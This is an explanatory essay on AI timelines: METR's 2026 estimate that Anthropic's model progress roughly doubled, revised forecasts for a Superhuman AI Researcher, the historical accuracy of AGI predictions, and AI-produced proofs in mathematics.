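Extra experiments also tend to yield less than the ones people would have run anyway. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports an Anthropic researcher's remark that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, they try far more. People presumably skipped the ideas that looked least promising, so ten times as many experiments won't bring ten times as many discoveries.

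Part of the progress in AI comes from larger training runs, which depend little on how fast people work. Suppose the pace of progress depends equally on research labour and computing power, so that it grows with the square root of each. For progress to go 1.7 times as fast on the same computing power, labour has to be 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive. If labour has only half that weight, it has to be more than eight times as productive. These weights are invented, but they show why a modest speed-up in overall progress would be more important than a large speed-up in researchers' work.

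### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure overall progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers and surveys, but didn't ask to try the models. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

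METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR, and according to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous. The result surprised METR's staff, who hadn't expected a marked acceleration because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power.

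The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported shortly before because METR included newer, unreleased models. Those models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. With only the released models, a sceptic could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off leap and that the underlying rate had not changed.

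The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for different ways of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. It could also be misleading, if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

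It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new technique can also speed up progress, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

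The staff METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they saw early signs that it soon might. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in the current one.

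METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and further automation could raise them more.

#### The redactions

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

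Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that it wasn't trying to look as if it were pulling ahead, even though it was preparing to sell shares at the time. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly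 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says that the models of mid-July may already have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What the other companies report

OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026. In the company's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Because their success is so uneven, people still have to do the slow parts of a project. OpenAI also didn't convert these rates into a pace of overall progress, so they are consistent with either a large or a small acceleration. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

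In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI development, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Then, in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's part in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

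Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind, or his remark may have been less careful than the October report. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview. The October report is still compatible with METR's findings, because one company can use AI in research more effectively than another. But the report does make it risky to treat Anthropic's pace as the pace of the whole field.

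### The November revision

On 10 November, five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is the figure you get if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

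All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his mind even more, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

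They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet the strictest common definition of AGI.

They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
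| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gives a date in 2027, but only if a software-only singularity happens.

The February date is the least reliable. Before METR's study, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x by November. To get the new date, the forecasters kept only the runs that had reached this level. But a result that improbable is a sign that the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs aren't a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the date moved later when they kept only runs with a speed-up of 1.2x in May as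 well, because the speed-up in those runs then grew more slowly up to November than in most of the original selection.

The simpler extrapolations avoid some of this difficulty. Several of them could be too cautious, because they don't assume that automation speeds up further. But most of the extrapolations rely on data from Anthropic, and some rely on staff surveys of the kind METR distrusts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results would be.

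METR's estimate could also be too high. If progress at Anthropic was only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2x. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. A contribution of 1.2x would match that expectation and give little reason to change the August forecasts.

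Thezvi draws the opposite lesson, arguing that people with inside information had been warning of short timelines for months and that anyone surprised by the study had been ignoring them. This is a fair criticism of forecasters who dismissed the companies' statements entirely, but it doesn't make the measurement more precise.

The remaining progress may also be harder to make than the trends imply. In October, AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. To reach the milestone in 2027, it has to go from assisting researchers to working without them in at most 14 months. Much of what it still lacks is judgment about open-ended questions, which the benchmarks measure least well.

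METR's study is still a good reason to move the dates earlier, because it includes unreleased models and measures the pace of progress itself. The forecasters' confidence is harder to justify. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that METR's estimate is about right, and would then put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 at 65%. If the estimate is much too high, they would put it at 15%. Their overall probability is

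0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.45

These inputs are invented, but with them 2027 is a serious possibility and still slightly less likely than not.

### What a doubled pace does to other dates

Most forecasters don't use the AI Futures Model, but they can still ask what a faster pace would do to their dates. Take a milestone that is ten years away at the old pace:

| Pace from now on | Wait |
|---|---|
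| Twice the old pace for one year, then back to normal | 9 years |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 5 years |
| Twice the old pace now, doubling again every year | about 2 years and 2 months |

All three start from the same observation. METR's study is evidence that the pace of AI development has doubled, at least at one company and on checkable tasks, but AGI's arrival date depends mainly on how the pace changes from here. Future pace depends on the returns to research, the supply of computing power for experiments and the tasks still left to people, and the evidence on these is thin or redacted.

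Forecasters also need to avoid counting the feedback from AI speeding up its own development twice. Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model already include it, so an observed speed-up should change their dates only if it is larger or comes earlier than the models implied. Halving the wait makes sense only for a forecast that assumed the old pace would continue.

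## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were much too soon, while most of the recent predictions about AI's progress have been too late. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many smaller predictions about test scores and revenue, which they can check within months or a few years. Nobody can yet check a predicted date in the 2030s.

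### The first failures

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this passage from a 1965 book. In 1980 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or find its way around an unfamiliar house.

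Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in their original context, thinks people exaggerate Simon's. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep a cost advantage in some manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. He was still wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he didn't predict that they would take every job.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". He may never have made his most notorious prediction, that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Darrach (1970) attributed it to him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature for Life magazine, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives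 good reasons to distrust the article, which misspells the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also describes Shakey rolling down a corridor in search of a block, but one of the robot's builders said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, 16 years later than his earlier guess, with a margin of ten years either way.

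These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022 without such machines, so the first two groups both expected them too early.

Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. The record through the early 1980s contains only one clear wave of promises of AGI, although people often say that researchers have promised it repeatedly.

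### Is AGI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill. They had expected this because experts do best when they get quick feedback, and people who predict AGI don't get it.

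They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. For 55 predictions they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death. A later check also found little support for the idea. If people fitted AI into their own lifetimes, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is almost zero (−0.017) in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data.

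The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good therefore each appeared among both the "experts" and the "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession. Of the researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% predicted that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups differ a lot, but the data for each are sparse.

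The paper's third argument was that predictions already known to have failed looked just like the rest, so the rest were probably no better. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the failed predictions are mostly short-range ones, because longer-range ones have had less time to fail. By 2012, a 1990 forecast of "20 years" had failed, but a 1990 forecast of "40 years" was still open. Comparing failed predictions with all predictions therefore gives little evidence of whether people have become better at forecasting.

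The data also come from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser traces about 70% of the cleaned set to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Public statements tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

Some groups' forecasts do cluster around 20 years away, but this needn't be a bias. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will have a median forecast of 20 years, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later and they still think the annual chance is 3.4%, their median will still be 20 years away. A person who said "20 years" in both 1990 and 2010 may therefore have been consistent, if they learned nothing in between that changed their estimate of the odds.

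### When forecasters became too slow

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got about 50%.

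Some forecasters learned from this. In the contest for 2023, the top MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, close to his median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers also improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Forecasters may not always have underestimated AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI found weak, inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023).

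#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of long-range forecasting about AI took place just before ChatGPT appeared. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, predict existential risks and related events. Over four stages, they revised their answers as they argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. Some outcomes wouldn't be known until 2100, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled participants would answer.

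For one question, superforecasters and experts estimated when a single AI would pass the tests in Metaculus's harder AGI question, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters (90% interval 2035 to 2120) and 2046 for the experts (2029 to 2097). The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. After four months of argument, the superforecasters agreed more closely on the date, but the AI specialists disagreed more than before.

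The participants' answers weren't very consistent. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070. People with settled views would not answer like this, so "2060" was less firm than its source suggests.

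Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Their accuracy differed on AI, where superforecasters gave the advances that happened an average probability of 9.7% and specialists gave them 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki (2026).

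Those averages leave out advances that didn't happen, and a forecaster who doubts everything would score well on those. They also come from only a few AI questions, since the 38 included questions about energy and weapons. Still, Steinhardt had found the same error a year earlier with different questions and different superforecasters.

### The scores for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Many of the forecasts come from the LEAP expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. Where the table gives his own forecast, he was more optimistic than most panelists.

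| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
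| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. By his estimate, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd isn't neutral, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and these results make his argument look stronger. But he also reports his own misses. Two of his five formal forecasts for LEAP were much too low, and his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and sales, but he notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

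His explanation of his errors probably applies to other forecasters too. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The researchers had expected a wait of 29 years, and it took 21 months. If a forecaster spreads a 50% chance over 29 years at a constant yearly rate, the chance of success within 21 months is

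1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) ≈ 4%

A good forecaster can occasionally give a 4% chance to something that then happens. But Todd himself had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that the date of this kind of event would be hard to predict. They distinguished results that come from steady work and money, which project managers predict fairly well, from results that need a new insight, such as solutions to famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Their distinction was sensible, but people who applied it to AI assumed that the insights would have to come at a human pace.

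### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough dated details for its writers to compare it with events line by line. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of progress relative to each measurable prediction. In aggregate, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

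The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. It comes from averaging within categories first, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. As more data arrived, the estimate rose to about 75% in July, and by August the estimated range was 70% to 90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events takes over 18 months, and at 90% it takes about 13 months.

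Progress can fall behind the AI 2027 scenario without being slower than its writers expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, but that his median had moved somewhat later by the time they published. By then the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year, which can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over decades. They kept the date partly because rewriting the story for 2028 would have been a lot of work.

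According to 80,000 Hours (2026), the writers expected AI to match the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in the story. The story has this happen roughly two years after publication, so they expected it to take about three and a half years, or a little under 60% of the story's pace. By that rough measure, even 65% of the story's pace was faster than they expected.

### Company leaders' missed dates

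AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its eleven by September 2026. Four had failed:

- Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Hinton, a researcher rather than a company head, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

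The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

This looks much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the website picks the most attention-grabbing claims and grades them as hits or misses. A prediction that comes true six months late therefore counts the same as one that never does. Todd instead measures the delay, and his rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

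That fits Altman's and Amodei's misses fairly well. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that programmers began handing substantial projects to AI agents in December 2025, and by the following summer Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged. It doesn't fit Hinton's miss, because he was predicting AI's effect on a profession, which depends on what else the job involves and on what hospitals are willing to change.

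### Three changes of mind in two years

Opinion about AGI has fluctuated more than AI's measured progress. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did things earlier models couldn't, and many people concluded that AGI was close. In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

By autumn the mood had reversed. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models better at everything, but the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours adds that more than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think, which companies couldn't keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. No one had visibly worked out how to get models to learn on the job. Over the year, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved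 from July 2031 to November 2033. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work.

Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had made agents useful for real programming, and several stronger models followed in February 2026. By mid-March the Metaculus median was back to September 2032. Wiblin had spent January on a piece explaining why AGI looked further away, and he later called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July his forecast for AGI had moved about a year earlier.

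The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising throughout at the faster rate that began in 2024. Steady progress can feel like a sudden jump when a tool becomes good enough to use. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task on 37% of attempts, so its user has to redo most of the work. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The AI had become less likely to make a mistake at each step, but it had acquired none of the abilities whose absence had discouraged people in the autumn.

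Such judgments can go out of date quickly. In his July review, Wiblin wrote that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't happened, "at least not yet", but by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Changing one's mind is right when the evidence changes, but there is a limit to how much a careful forecaster should move. Let *p* be someone's probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date. Then p(1 − p) measures how unsure they are, and it falls to zero once they know the answer. If they weigh evidence correctly, the squares of all their changes in *p* will add up, on average, to the amount by which p(1 − p) has fallen. Suppose someone goes from 20% to 40% and back to 20%. The squared changes add up to

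0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08

But p(1 − p) is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so the forecaster is exactly as unsure as before, despite having moved half as much as should have been needed to settle the question. One round trip like this may be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to the latest model. 80,000 Hours suspects that opinion overshot in both directions.

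The swings in forecasts are stronger evidence against confident individuals than against Metaculus. Its median moved by 28 months during 2025, but at one point the middle 50% of its probability distribution spanned more than eleven years, so its users had allowed for a change of that size. Someone who felt sure in the spring of 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2027, or sure that autumn that it would arrive in the late 2030s, had not allowed for such a change.

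### From test scores to AGI

Forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue can be checked because the results are known by the forecast date. Forecasts of AGI can so far only be proven wrong, because none can come true before AGI exists. Anyone who predicted AGI by 1978 was wrong, but a prediction of 2040 can't be judged yet. Every prediction of powered flight whose date had passed by 1902 had also failed, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. We would therefore see the same record of failed AGI predictions today whether AGI is two years away or two hundred.

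*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for lessons in other fields' forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because they were too vague to judge. Researchers have therefore proposed judging forecasters by their short-term accuracy instead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggested checking individual experts against the many milestones they expected within a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months away, because a US intelligence programme found between 2011 and 2015 that scoring forecasts identifies the people and methods that are more accurate than the rest.

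Keeping score shows who predicts AI's test results well. Whether that skill carries over to AGI depends on what AGI is still waiting for. If AGI needs several abilities, it arrives only when the last of them does:

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master mathematics and programming by 2035 and lasting memory by 2045, and so expected AGI in 2045. If AI masters mathematics and programming in 2028 instead, the AGI forecast stays at 2045 unless the forecaster decides that the same mistake, such as underrating the effect of larger investments, also made the date for memory too late. The forecaster could reasonably suspect this, but couldn't confirm it from a FrontierMath score.

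Many AI researchers of Simon's generation believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing else. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, and to solve a great mathematical problem only around 2054. In fact, AI solved such a problem while it still struggled to run a café.

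The underestimates of 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence mainly against late dates for work that AI companies can train and test directly. Someone who thought AI wouldn't do most programming until 2040, for example, should now expect it much sooner. But forecasters have almost no scored predictions to go by if their AGI dates depend on when AI will learn from experience or run a business for years.

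## Do present methods lead to general intelligence?

The leading AI systems of 2026 all come from one family of methods. Developers train a large neural network to predict text and images, train it further by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and then give it time to reason and tools to use. If these methods can eventually cover nearly all cognitive work, the remaining uncertainty about AGI is mostly how long it will take and how much it will cost. If they can't, AGI will first require a new invention, and trends in computing power and test scores are a poor guide to when that will come.

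### One recipe in many fields

A single model now does work that used to need separate kinds of AI. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, started from an empty folder and in eight days built an operating system that boots on a laptop, coordinating more than 1,000 helper agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids (protein shells that can carry gene therapies) it attempted. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics and controlled physical robots on tasks it had never trained for.

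Researchers who expect present methods to lead to general intelligence often cite the "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know about a field.

Some people think present methods have already produced AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened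 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers which park and water projects were coming. It is unclear whether anyone will buy the service.

Each success in a new field makes it more likely that present methods will work in the next one, but the fields so far aren't a random sample. Developers started where data was plentiful and mistakes were easy to spot, so the remaining work is probably harder for these methods.

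### The mathematics of 2026

Critics used to say that language models could only rearrange what people had already written. Famous open problems are a good test of this claim because nobody has written down the answers.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Some of these zeros, at the negative even numbers, are easy to find. According to the hypothesis, all the others lie on one line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

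In August 2026 Anthropic's staff told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, when the first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper agents. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis, which says that all of them do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude drew on decades of work by mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude seemed to have supplied.

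The magazine still judged the Riemann hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable, since even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line could still leave exceptions too rare to affect the percentage. But on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it was first 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

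The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, gives a clearer view of invention. It concerns puzzles in which every constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one variable fixes the value that the other must take. Take any small ε and δ. If the variables can have enough different values, the conjecture says it is NP-hard (in practice, hopeless for large puzzles) to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

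- some assignment of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints;
- no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

An algorithm from the 1990s can divide any network into two groups so that it cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible division. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is also NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture on 6 October. It is hard to call the proof a rearrangement of existing ideas, because Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said it contains a completely new construction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

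AI has not succeeded in mathematics mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the LessWrong forum, looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

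AI can therefore do original work, if that means finding an argument nobody had found before. But people had already posed these problems, stated them exactly and agreed that they mattered. Solving famous problems gives little evidence of another kind of originality, which is needed to choose a question worth years of effort or to invent a theory before anyone knows what it is for.

### What a checker adds

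The October release also shows that a model can be valuable in mathematics even when it fails on most problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That rate would be unacceptable for a doctor, but it was a major success in mathematics because a failed proof does little harm once someone has found the mistake.

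Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. With a perfect checker, the chance that 30 attempts include a correct answer is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Without a checker, the user can't tell which three or so of the 30 answers are right. Checkable answers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so they help both in training models and in using them.

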